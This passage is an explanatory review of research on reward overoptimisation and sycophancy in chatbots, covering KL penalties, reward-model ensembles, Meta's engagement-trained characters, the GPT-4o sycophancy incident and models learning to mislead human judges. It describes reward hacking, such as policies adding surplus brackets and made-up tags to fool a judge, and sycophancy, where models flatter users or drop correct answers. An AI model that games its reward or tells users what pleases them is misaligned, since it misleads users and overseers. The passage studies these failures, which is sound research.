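*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall with another family of models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. Removing the separate reward model therefore does not avoid the problem. A quadratic curve in d, the shape found for best-of-N, fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the rise and fall.

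Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They treat each reply's quality as a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that no method can beat

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The formula contains two ceilings, and the lower one applies. The ceiling from K explains why quality at first rises with the square root of the divergence. The ceiling from M exists because M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, and nobody can do better than choose the best relevant reply among those the data covers. The best of n normal draws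 lies only about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, so the ceiling rises very slowly.

In practice, K should grow with the logarithm of M. With ten times as many comparisons, the policy can diverge by 2.3 more units, which for best-of-N means about ten times as many drafts. Optimising beyond this risks training on errors, though stopping short of it wastes data.

In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and smaller reward models then chose among up to 8,192 replies per prompt. For the smallest reward model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 99.0% for log M and 57.1% for M. With noisy labels, log M fitted the results for this model slightly better than its square root did. The steeply diminishing returns are therefore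 well established, but the square-root form is less so. The experiments used no human labels, and they imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting existing replies instead of training a policy.

### When a KL penalty helps

The usual defence is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted like early stopping: the policy ended up closer to its starting point, but its gold score at any given distance was no better than without the penalty. They warned that this result might depend on their settings.

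One weakness of the penalty is that it doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's replies contain an invented reference, and training raises this to 10% without changing anything else. The divergence is 0.1 · log 10 + 0.9 · log(0.9/0.99), or about 0.14, far below the 6.25 at the peak in the example above. A policy can therefore acquire a serious fault with only a small penalty if the reward model scores that fault highly, while a harmless change of style throughout its replies may incur a much larger penalty.

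Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared training with and without the penalty for three kinds of reward. They also tried an alternative, gradient regularisation, which steers training away from places where a small change to the model would change the reward sharply. They reason that a hacked reward is often a narrow peak, where an odd bit of formatting raises the score. All the models below are versions of Qwen 2.5. The first three rows give win rates against reference answers, and the others give accuracy on school mathematics.

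| Reward, and size of the policy | Before | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model, 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Learned reward model, 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Learned reward model, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Small language model as judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Small language model as judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
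| Fixed rule that checks the answer, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Fixed rule that checks the answer, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The penalty made the largest difference with the judge, which was easy to exploit even though it was given the correct answer. Without a penalty, policies learned to raise their scores by adding surplus brackets and made-up formatting tags, and the larger policy's accuracy fell to 1.9%. With the fixed rule there was less to exploit, and the penalty mostly held the policy back, lowering the smaller model's accuracy by eight points and making no clear difference to the larger one's. These results support some developers' choice to drop the penalty for mathematics and keep it for learned rewards.

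Optimising too hard caused problems even with the rule-based reward, which gave points for the right format as well as the right answer. Without regularisation, the small policy concentrated on the format. On harder mathematics, an unpenalised policy kept improving on the easiest questions after step 250, while its accuracy on the hardest fell from 15.2% to 14.3%.

Part of the penalty's drawback is that it ties the model to a fixed starting point. On a summarisation task, Ackermann and colleagues periodically reset the reference model to the current policy, and a one-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 62.2% to 78.1%. In theory, these resets lead to the same best policy as a weaker penalty, but no weaker penalty matched the result, so the path training takes must also matter. Gradient regularisation does not protect against errors that are broad and flat. A reward model that overrates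 every kind of flattery by about the same amount might have such an error.

### Several reward models instead of one

Averaging the scores of several reward models may cancel out their random errors. With five models whose errors are independent, averaging cuts the variance of the error to a fifth. A more cautious developer can use the lowest of the five scores, or subtract points when the scores differ, so that a reply does well only if every model scores it highly.

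*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested all three options with five reward models, trained on the same data but with different random seeds. With best-of-N at up to 12,500 drafts, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single model, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. The cautious methods showed no over-optimisation, but averaging did when labels were noisy. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced the decline without removing it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 removed the rest without noticeably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to do the same, which reduced quality considerably.

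These reward models were small (44 million parameters in the main tests), and their errors were partly independent. Errors that the models share are a bigger worry. If the labellers preferred jargon, every model trained on their labels learns to reward it, and averaging five such models doesn't reduce the bias. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found several kinds of reward hacking that survived for this reason. Ensembles worked better when their members differed from pretraining onwards, but even those members made similar mistakes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the trained policy approaches the one that is best for the members' average reward, including any shared bias.

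An ensemble of reward models is worth using against noise, and it doesn't have to use much compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* got about the same gold score from a single model with three scoring layers as from three whole models. But agreement among an ensemble's members is weak evidence that a reply is good.

### Stopping early, or asking again

Early stopping adds no computation to training, and because the quality curve is flat near its peak, stopping slightly too early or too late does little harm. The peak is hard to find because the reward doesn't show where it is. A developer therefore has to check another measure of quality, such as fresh human judgments or a live test, often enough to catch the peak.

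Refreshing the data addresses the cause by keeping the replies being scored similar to those the reward model was trained on. The developer trains the policy for a while, collects comparisons of its new replies, retrains the reward model and then resumes training the policy. Gao and colleagues predicted from their formula that the final gain rises by b · d · log k if k rounds each cover an equal part of the distance d and the constants stay the same. The second round adds 0.69 · b · d, the third 0.41 · b · d and the fourth 0.29 · b · d, so returns diminish quickly.

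In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested iterated RLHF over four rounds, using a policy with 410 million parameters and a larger "gold" reward model as a substitute for human judges. After one round, the gold score fell below zero at high divergence. After four rounds, it stayed positive with every method they compared for combining the data. Improvement levelled off after about three rounds, in line with a logarithmic curve, and a little over-optimisation remained.

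Training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked better than using only the latest batch or a fixed-size sample. Restarting the policy from the SFT model in every round worked best. A policy that continued from the previous round kept the faults it had learned, and once it had badly over-optimised, a better reward model could not correct it. Both details affected the results more than the choice of ensemble. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds gave no significant gain over using the newest one.

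Wolf and colleagues found that starting each round where the last one stopped was the least reliable choice. This casts some doubt on the calculation by Gao and colleagues, which assumes that training continues this way. It also suggests that a company may find it harder to fix an over-trained chatbot with more training than to go back to an earlier version.

### Meta's fifteen versions

Researchers in laboratory studies can check a gold model at any time, but Meta had to find the peak with real users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie et al., March 2026) describes how the company optimized for engagement over 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven versions came before the public launch in July 2024, and eight more followed by April 2025.

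Each version went through the same loop:

1. Users, staff and contractors chat with the current model. Meta filters the conversations for safety and privacy, removes near-duplicates and limits any one character to 3% of the sample.
2. Trained annotators compare pairs of replies and choose the more engaging. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor replies.
3. Meta trains preference models on the comparisons, and user-signal models on what users did, such as tapping a thumbs-up or continuing within ten minutes.
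4. Candidate models write several replies to recent prompts, and the highest-scoring replies become example answers.
5. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model goes through SFT on these and other examples, then a small amount of DPO for urgent fixes, then reinforcement learning against a preference model.
6. The new version faces offline checks, then a seven-day A/B test in which typically 10% of traffic goes to the new version and 10% to the current one.

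Meta used two preference models. One scores each reply separately and supplies the reward, while the other compares two replies and picks the better one. In the offline checks, the win rate is the share of prompts on which a preference model ranks the new version's reply above the old version's.

The A/B tests measured breadth and depth. Breadth is how regularly users were active during the week, averaged over everyone in the group. Depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among active users. The win rates below come from the model that supplies the reward.

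| Version | Win rate on user traffic | Win rate on internal traffic | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
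| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 looked like the best yet on user traffic, with a win rate of 70.7%. On internal traffic, which came from staff and contractors, it lost to its predecessor more often than it won. With users, breadth did not change and depth fell by 2.9% (±2.7 points), a small loss only just distinguishable from zero. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the policy to write replies that the reward model could not judge reliably. The second preference model was there partly to catch this, but it was built from the same data and made the same mistake, as Eisenstein and colleagues would have expected. It gave version 12 a win rate of 66.8% on user traffic.

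Meta then decided that the win rate should stay below 65%, and ideally be about 60%. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within this limit, but their table lists version 14 at 68.1%. Applied strictly, the limit would have blocked versions 11 and 14, which brought the two largest gains in breadth. The gap between the two kinds of traffic distinguishes the failed release more clearly, since it was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for any other. Only one of the eight releases failed, so neither rule has been tested much, but a gap that wide is a better reason to hold back a release than a high win rate alone.

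Some gains in the table did not come from the reward. Version 9 introduced image generation on request, which by itself raised breadth by 1.7%, and version 10 let the model send pictures without being asked.

### Reward models that age

Meta tested four generations of its preference model on every batch of comparisons from the autumn and winter of 2024, measuring how often each generation agreed with annotators who had judged ready-made conversations.

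| Trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

On conversations that annotators had held themselves, the September reward model was 60.8% accurate on its own batch but only 50.3% accurate on the next batch, October's, which is about the same as guessing. Adding new data restored the accuracy without harming performance on older batches, consistent with Wolf and colleagues' advice to keep all the data. Nie and colleagues credit this partly to annotation guidelines that hardly changed, so old and new labels did not contradict each other.

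The age of the prompts also mattered. In an A/B test of two models that started from the same checkpoint, the one trained on prompts from conversations with the latest version beat the one trained on prompts from older conversations by 10.6% in depth and 1.6% in breadth. This is the best evidence from live users that fresh data helps, although it concerns the prompts used in reinforcement learning, not new labels.

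### Signals and habits that mislead

The user-signal models seemed promising, because their predictions of thumbs-up and continuation largely agreed with the preference model. Nie and colleagues list four biases that made them unsuitable as a reward in reinforcement learning:

- users seldom give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question and save it for the final answer, so the model favours wordy answers over questions
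- users often react at the end of a chat, amid thanks and good wishes, so the model favours flattery and farewells, as in Meta's earlier "bye" case
- reactions are much more common in some uses than in others, such as romantic role-play and image requests, so the model can predict them from the kind of conversation
- a user who is already pleased tends to react well to whatever comes next, so the model gives too much weight to earlier turns

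Some of these biases can do more harm than others, because the policy learns only from differences in reward between replies to the same prompt. An equal bonus for every reply in a romantic conversation therefore has no effect, but the policy can learn to exploit a bonus for wordiness or farewells, which some replies get and others don't.

Meta at first looked for difficult prompts by choosing those whose replies had low average scores. Long conversations score lower regardless of quality, so this method selected role-play and romantic prompts four times too often. The team switched to choosing prompts whose replies varied most in score.

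Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from replies before the reward model scored them, so it could not reward emojis directly. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They attribute the rise to the language model's tendency to copy the style of the conversation so far, since the training prompts were full of emojis. Alternatively, the reward model may have given higher scores to a bubbly tone, and the emojis came with it, but they did not test this. A training run with emojis also removed from the prompts would help distinguish the two explanations.

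Hiding a feature from the reward model did not stop the feature from spreading. Meta now cleans the prompts too, and tracks such habits in chosen and rejected replies and after each stage of training. Using a program to strip overused phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown" from prompts and example answers reduced repetitive phrases by 60% in live use.

Nie and colleagues also call version 12's use of emojis aggressive, but their table does not support this. Emojis appear in 16.7% of version 12's replies, compared with 20.2% of version 10's. The exact cause of the failure remains unclear.

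Throughout the project, the A/B test served as the gold model, and it measured one week of engagement. Meta also checked safety, needless refusals and preachiness, but none of the published results show whether talking to the characters made people better off. If longer chats were bad for some users, those chats would still have counted as progress in the loop, and neither the win-rate limit nor the comparison with internal traffic would have detected the harm.

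## How approval becomes sycophancy

People tend to approve of replies that agree with them, so a chatbot trained on approval can learn to agree when it shouldn't. Sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or validating users at the expense of the truth or the users' interests. Researchers have looked for its causes at every stage from raters' choices to a live product. They found that reward can amplify sycophancy, but that chatbots acquire much of it before reinforcement learning begins.

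### What raters choose

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, made the first detailed case that preference data encourages sycophancy. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then fitted a formula to predict from those features which reply people preferred. The formula was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. People were also more likely to prefer the more truthful reply, and no single feature changed the probability of a reply being preferred by more than about 6%.

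In a second experiment, on 266 common misconceptions, the reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the false beliefs and couldn't look anything up, so their errors probably reflect the difficulty of spotting a well-written falsehood more than any pleasure in being agreed with.

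Neither experiment shows how often raters reward inappropriate agreement, because agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), therefore used a grading model to judge the user's claim before judging the reply. The grader labelled each claim with a category such as valid, invalid or contested, then scored the reply from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). In a check on 299 examples, the grader matched the human majority 92% of the time on whether agreement was inappropriate.

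The researchers applied it to three public datasets. Each gap below is the share of pairs in which people chose the more agreeable reply minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Who chose | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers in the role of users | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
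| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and appears mostly where agreement is appropriate. That describes two of the datasets better than the third, Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions. There, the gap was widest when a user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Even appropriate agreement might cause trouble, since a reward model trained mostly on valid claims could learn that agreement itself earns reward. The researchers only examined labels and did not train a chatbot on them, so their results don't show how much sycophancy these gaps would produce.

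### How optimisation amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimising a reward makes a chatbot agree more often. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let A be 1 if a reply endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it, so that the average of A is the rate of agreement. Write E₀ for an average over the starting model's replies, so that the Z in the formula for the best policy is E₀[ exp(r/β) ]. That formula then gives the new rate of agreement:

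E[A] = E₀[ A · exp(r/β) ] / Z

Subtracting the starting rate E₀[A] from both sides gives

E[A] − E₀[A] = ( E₀[ A · exp(r/β) ] − E₀[A] · E₀[ exp(r/β) ] ) / Z

The numerator is, by definition, the covariance between A and exp(r/β). It is positive when agreement is over-represented among the replies with the highest rewards. If optimisation is weak, meaning that β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β and Z is close to 1. The change is then approximately

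E[A] − E₀[A] ≈ (1/β) · Cov₀(A, r) = (1/β) · p · (1 − p) · gap

where p is the starting rate of agreement and the gap is the average reward of agreeing replies minus that of correcting ones. For the weak business plan described earlier, the covariance is 0.3 · 0.7 · 0.5 = 0.105, so at β = 0.5 the formula predicts a rise of 21 percentage points, close to the true 24.

The factor p · (1 − p) is largest when the model is equally likely to agree with the user or correct them, and close to zero when it nearly always does one or the other. A biased reward therefore does the most damage on questions where the chatbot started near an even split. The covariance also depends on the starting model's own replies, so the same reward can make one chatbot more sycophantic and another less so. This may help explain why Sharma and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with Claude 2's reward model made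 the chatbot more likely to repeat users' mistakes, while best-of-N selection with the same reward model, applied to a different starting model, made such repetition rarer.

The difference in average reward between agreeing and correcting replies can be a misleading guide to the effect of strong optimisation. Suppose a model agrees with users half the time and corrects them otherwise, and every correction earns a reward of 1. Nine in ten agreeing replies are clumsy and earn 0, but the tenth is charming and earns 3. Agreement earns only 0.3 on average, so weak optimisation makes it rarer. Strong optimisation makes it more common, because the charming agreeing replies earn the highest reward.

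| β | Rate of agreement |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 1 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 85% |

As β falls, the charming replies come to dominate. A developer who tested this reward with light training would have seen sycophancy fall.

Shapira and colleagues also trace the gap to the raters. With Bradley–Terry scores, the gap equals the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing reply over the correcting one, which can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose raters choose agreement 60% of the time over nine in ten corrections, but only 1% of the time over the rest, which are unusually clear. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons, yet the average log-odds is 0.9 · 0.41 − 0.1 · 4.60, or about −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favours correction.

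These results assume unlimited comparison data, a reward model flexible enough to fit them, and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. Real training meets none of those conditions, so the researchers tested the prediction on public reward models. For each prompt containing a false belief, they generated 64 replies with instructions to agree with the belief and 64 with instructions to correct it. On 30–40% of the prompts, the reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score. Best-of-N selection then increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest, as the theory predicts.

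They conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the replies, because a rater who shares the misconception will favour the reply that repeats it. The high Chatbot Arena figure fits this idea, but that dataset differs from the others in too many ways to confirm it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a more controlled test of how a reward shapes behaviour, changing only the reward in training. They screened thousands of values and chose 20 that were likely to make a grading model favour agreement, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. For each value, Claude Opus wrote one rubric that promoted it and another that promoted its opposite. Nobody told Claude Opus to reward agreement, but its rubric for social harmony favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

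The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, separately on each of the 40 rubrics. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to promote a value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases on average, compared with 36.9% for the models trained on the opposites. The first group's rate was higher for all 20 values, and the average gap grew from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.1 at step 250 and 3.0 at the end. For 20 values picked at random, the rate was higher for some and lower for others. Well-meant criteria can teach sycophancy, but in this experiment the effect was small even for values chosen to produce it.

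The correction that Shapira and colleagues propose is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief. The amount that exactly cancels the amplification is

λ = β · log( m₁ / m₀ )

where m₁ and m₀ are the starting model's averages of exp(r/β) over agreeing and correcting replies. If the formula gives a negative number, no penalty is needed. In the example with the charming replies, a penalty of 0.86 at β = 0.5 would keep agreement at 50% instead of letting it rise to 85%. Of all the policies that agree no more often than the starting model, this one stays closest to what normal training would produce.

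Shapira and colleagues did not train a chatbot this way, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. The method needs a detector that recognises both false beliefs and subtle endorsements of them, and training would exploit the detector's mistakes. The method also only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so a model that starts out sycophantic stays that way.

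### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed chatbot began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI completed the release the next day. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

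The update combined several changes, including newer data and better use of memory and user feedback. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes these ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

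The covariance formula shows how this could happen. When a developer adds weighted rewards together, their covariances with flattery add up with the same weights. Suppose the covariance is −0.10 for the primary reward and +0.20 for the thumbs reward. If the weights sum to one, training discourages flattery when the thumbs reward has less than a third of the weight and encourages it when the thumbs reward has more. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

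Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's offline tests, including those of behaviour, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, though the company had discussed the risk internally and was researching related problems. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable results and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

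The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the fault. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so the test partly measured the same approval that the new reward had trained the model to win.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. This reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

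OpenAI then changed its release process. It said that problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception could now block a launch, even on the basis of testers' impressions and even if A/B tests looked good. It also promised to:

- add tests for sycophancy to the release process
- give hands-on testing more weight
- offer some versions to volunteers first
- announce even small updates, along with their known limitations

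OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement published days earlier, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Neither statement said OpenAI would stop using thumbs ratings as a reward.

OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and it remains a plausible reconstruction rather than an experimental result. The company published no comparison of otherwise identical models trained with and without the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't separate its effect from that of the other changes. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it worsen the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

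### Sycophancy before reinforcement learning

Sharma and colleagues (2023) noted that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and inferred that pretraining and SFT had probably contributed. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The table gives each model's sycophancy scores just before and after preference training, which used DPO or a closely related method in all three cases.

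| What the test counts as sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Siding with the user's stated opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Validating or deferring to a user who wants advice | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues emphasise that the models had reached at least 92% of their later scores by the end of SFT. That figure somewhat overstates SFT's contribution on the opinion test, because a model with no bias would score about 50%. Counting only the score above 50%, Tülu 3 had reached 83% of its later level by the end of SFT. Their conclusion still holds for these models, since most of the sycophancy on these tests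 was present before preference training began.

Human approval may still have contributed to the sycophancy, however. Much of the SFT data came from leading commercial models, which had been through preference training themselves. An open model that imitates their answers may inherit sycophancy that the commercial models' raters helped to create. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence.

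In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect of preference training on one of the same models, OLMo 3 7B. They asked it multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then had the user object in one of 11 ways. The model abandoned its answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. Both teams found a slight fall for Tülu 3, so they agree on the direction of the change in both models but differ on the size of the increase in OLMo 3. Their tests differed enough to account for some of that gap. Yang and colleagues used open-ended mathematical and medical questions with up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals, and on that test OLMo 3 already gave way 60.5% of the time before DPO.

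Blank and colleagues also found that human approval had little to do with the increase. For half of the preference pairs, OLMo 3's developers had simply labelled answers from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as better than answers from a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model gave way to objections 22.5 times as often. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, while training on them with the labels reversed cut it to 0.6%. The preference data contained no example of a model giving way to a mistaken user, so the policy apparently learned the large model's tendency from small differences spread across thousands of ordinary answers.

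Some of the remaining disagreement comes from using "sycophancy" for two behaviours. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured both in 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In one test, the question came with a claim such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model moved towards the suggested answer, and moved further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who is usually wrong. Later training changed the strength of these effects but almost never their order.

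In the other test, the model answered first and the user then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers. Every further-trained model changed its answer more often than its base model, even when the researchers compared answers given with equal confidence. This increase was already present after SFT. In Tülu 3, preference training then reduced it, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage. When the user suggested a different answer instead of only objecting, the further-trained models switched to it in 61–100% of cases, and several switched about as often when they had been almost certain.

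Pretraining seems to teach models to treat a user's claim as evidence, and later training teaches them to give in during a conversation. Yao and colleagues warn against judging a model by how often it changes its answer. Later training makes models more certain, so a claim can influence them as strongly as before without changing their answer.

### Warmth, and what counts as a fault

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can produce sycophancy even if nobody selects for agreement. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took real chatbot conversations and had the replies rewritten in a warmer tone without changing their content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies. The warm models made 7.4 percentage points more errors than the originals on ordinary factual questions. The gap was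 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness.

Three of the models also had second versions trained on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct tone. Their error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so fine-tuning by itself did not cause the damage. Except for the smallest, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer relying on those tests could easily miss the problem.

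Many users still want warmth. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises experiments in which people rated sycophantic replies as better, put more trust in the models that gave them, and were more willing to use those models again. According to Surge AI, a company that supplies human evaluations, some users complained that GPT-5 was stiff and robotic when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with it in August 2025. These users may have missed the flattery or just a harmless, friendly manner, and a thumbs-up doesn't show which of the two a user liked.

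Researchers disagree about what counts as sycophancy. The opinion test used by Yang and colleagues counts any agreement with a user's view, including views on politics and philosophy that have no correct answer. Their advice test counts emotional validation, which a grieving user may reasonably want. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count agreement only when the claim should be challenged, which is closer to the harm at issue but depends on a grader's judgment of who is right. Scores from different tests therefore can't be compared directly, and a chatbot could improve its score on one of them just by becoming colder.

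### How current models score

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran the widest recent comparison under a single definition, testing 14 models on 3,298 messages written to invite unwarranted agreement. Rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models near zero. The newest models tested were Claude 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the figures do not cover the GPT-6 or Claude 5 generations.

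On average, models gave in most often to the users who seemed least willing to hear disagreement, 34.2% of the time compared with 14.0% for the most open users. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 7.0 points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message. The users and their profiles were synthetic, and the results measure how sensitive models are to such information, not how often real users encounter the problem.

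OpenAI reported much less sycophancy in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o. In the GPT-5 system card, which describes the model's safety testing, the main chat model scored 0.052 for sycophancy on a fixed set of messages, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early measurements on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. Progress across the field has been uneven. Vladimir Gubailovsky reported in the Russian magazine TechInsider that Stanford researchers found nearly half of the known weaknesses of language models had faded, on average 16 months after they were first described, but three had grown, including the tendency to agree with users.

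Experiments on open models give a better idea of which changes to training help. Reversing OLMo 3's labels nearly eliminated capitulation, but only by teaching the model to prefer a far weaker model's answers, which few developers would accept. A more practical option is to take the preferred answers from a varied pool of models rather than from one large model. In OLMo 3, pairs made this way produced less than half of the increase in capitulation caused by the full dataset. Developers could also measure how often each model capitulates before using its answers, because the ratio between the preferred and rejected models' capitulation rates predicted the trained chatbot's sycophancy well (R² = 0.76 across 15 pairs of models).

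## Rewards for answers that look right

A sycophantic reply wins approval by matching what the user already believes. Even when the user has no opinion on a subject, a false reply can win approval if the person or model judging it can't tell that it is false. Training then reinforces whatever made the reply look right.

Suppose a chatbot's answers are right with probability p, and the judge approves right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability f. The average reward is

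p · a + (1 − p) · f

Suppose a chatbot answers correctly with probability p, and a judge approves correct answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability f. If each approval gives a reward of 1, the average reward is pa + (1 − p)f. It rises if the chatbot is right more often, but also if its wrong answers become more convincing. With p = 0.5, a = 0.7 and f = 0.4, raising accuracy by ten percentage points adds 0.03 to the average reward, while getting the judge to approve wrong answers ten points more often adds 0.05. A judge with an answer key has a = 1 and f = 0, so only accuracy raises the reward. If the judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones at all, a equals f and extra accuracy adds nothing.

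### Convincing people in a hurry

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of this with human judges. It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Its reward came from a reward model trained either on people's verdicts on such arguments or on votes from Chatbot Arena.

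In the programming task, problems had an average of 34 tests each, and a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest. The researchers chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked each program with only two or three simple tests of their own.

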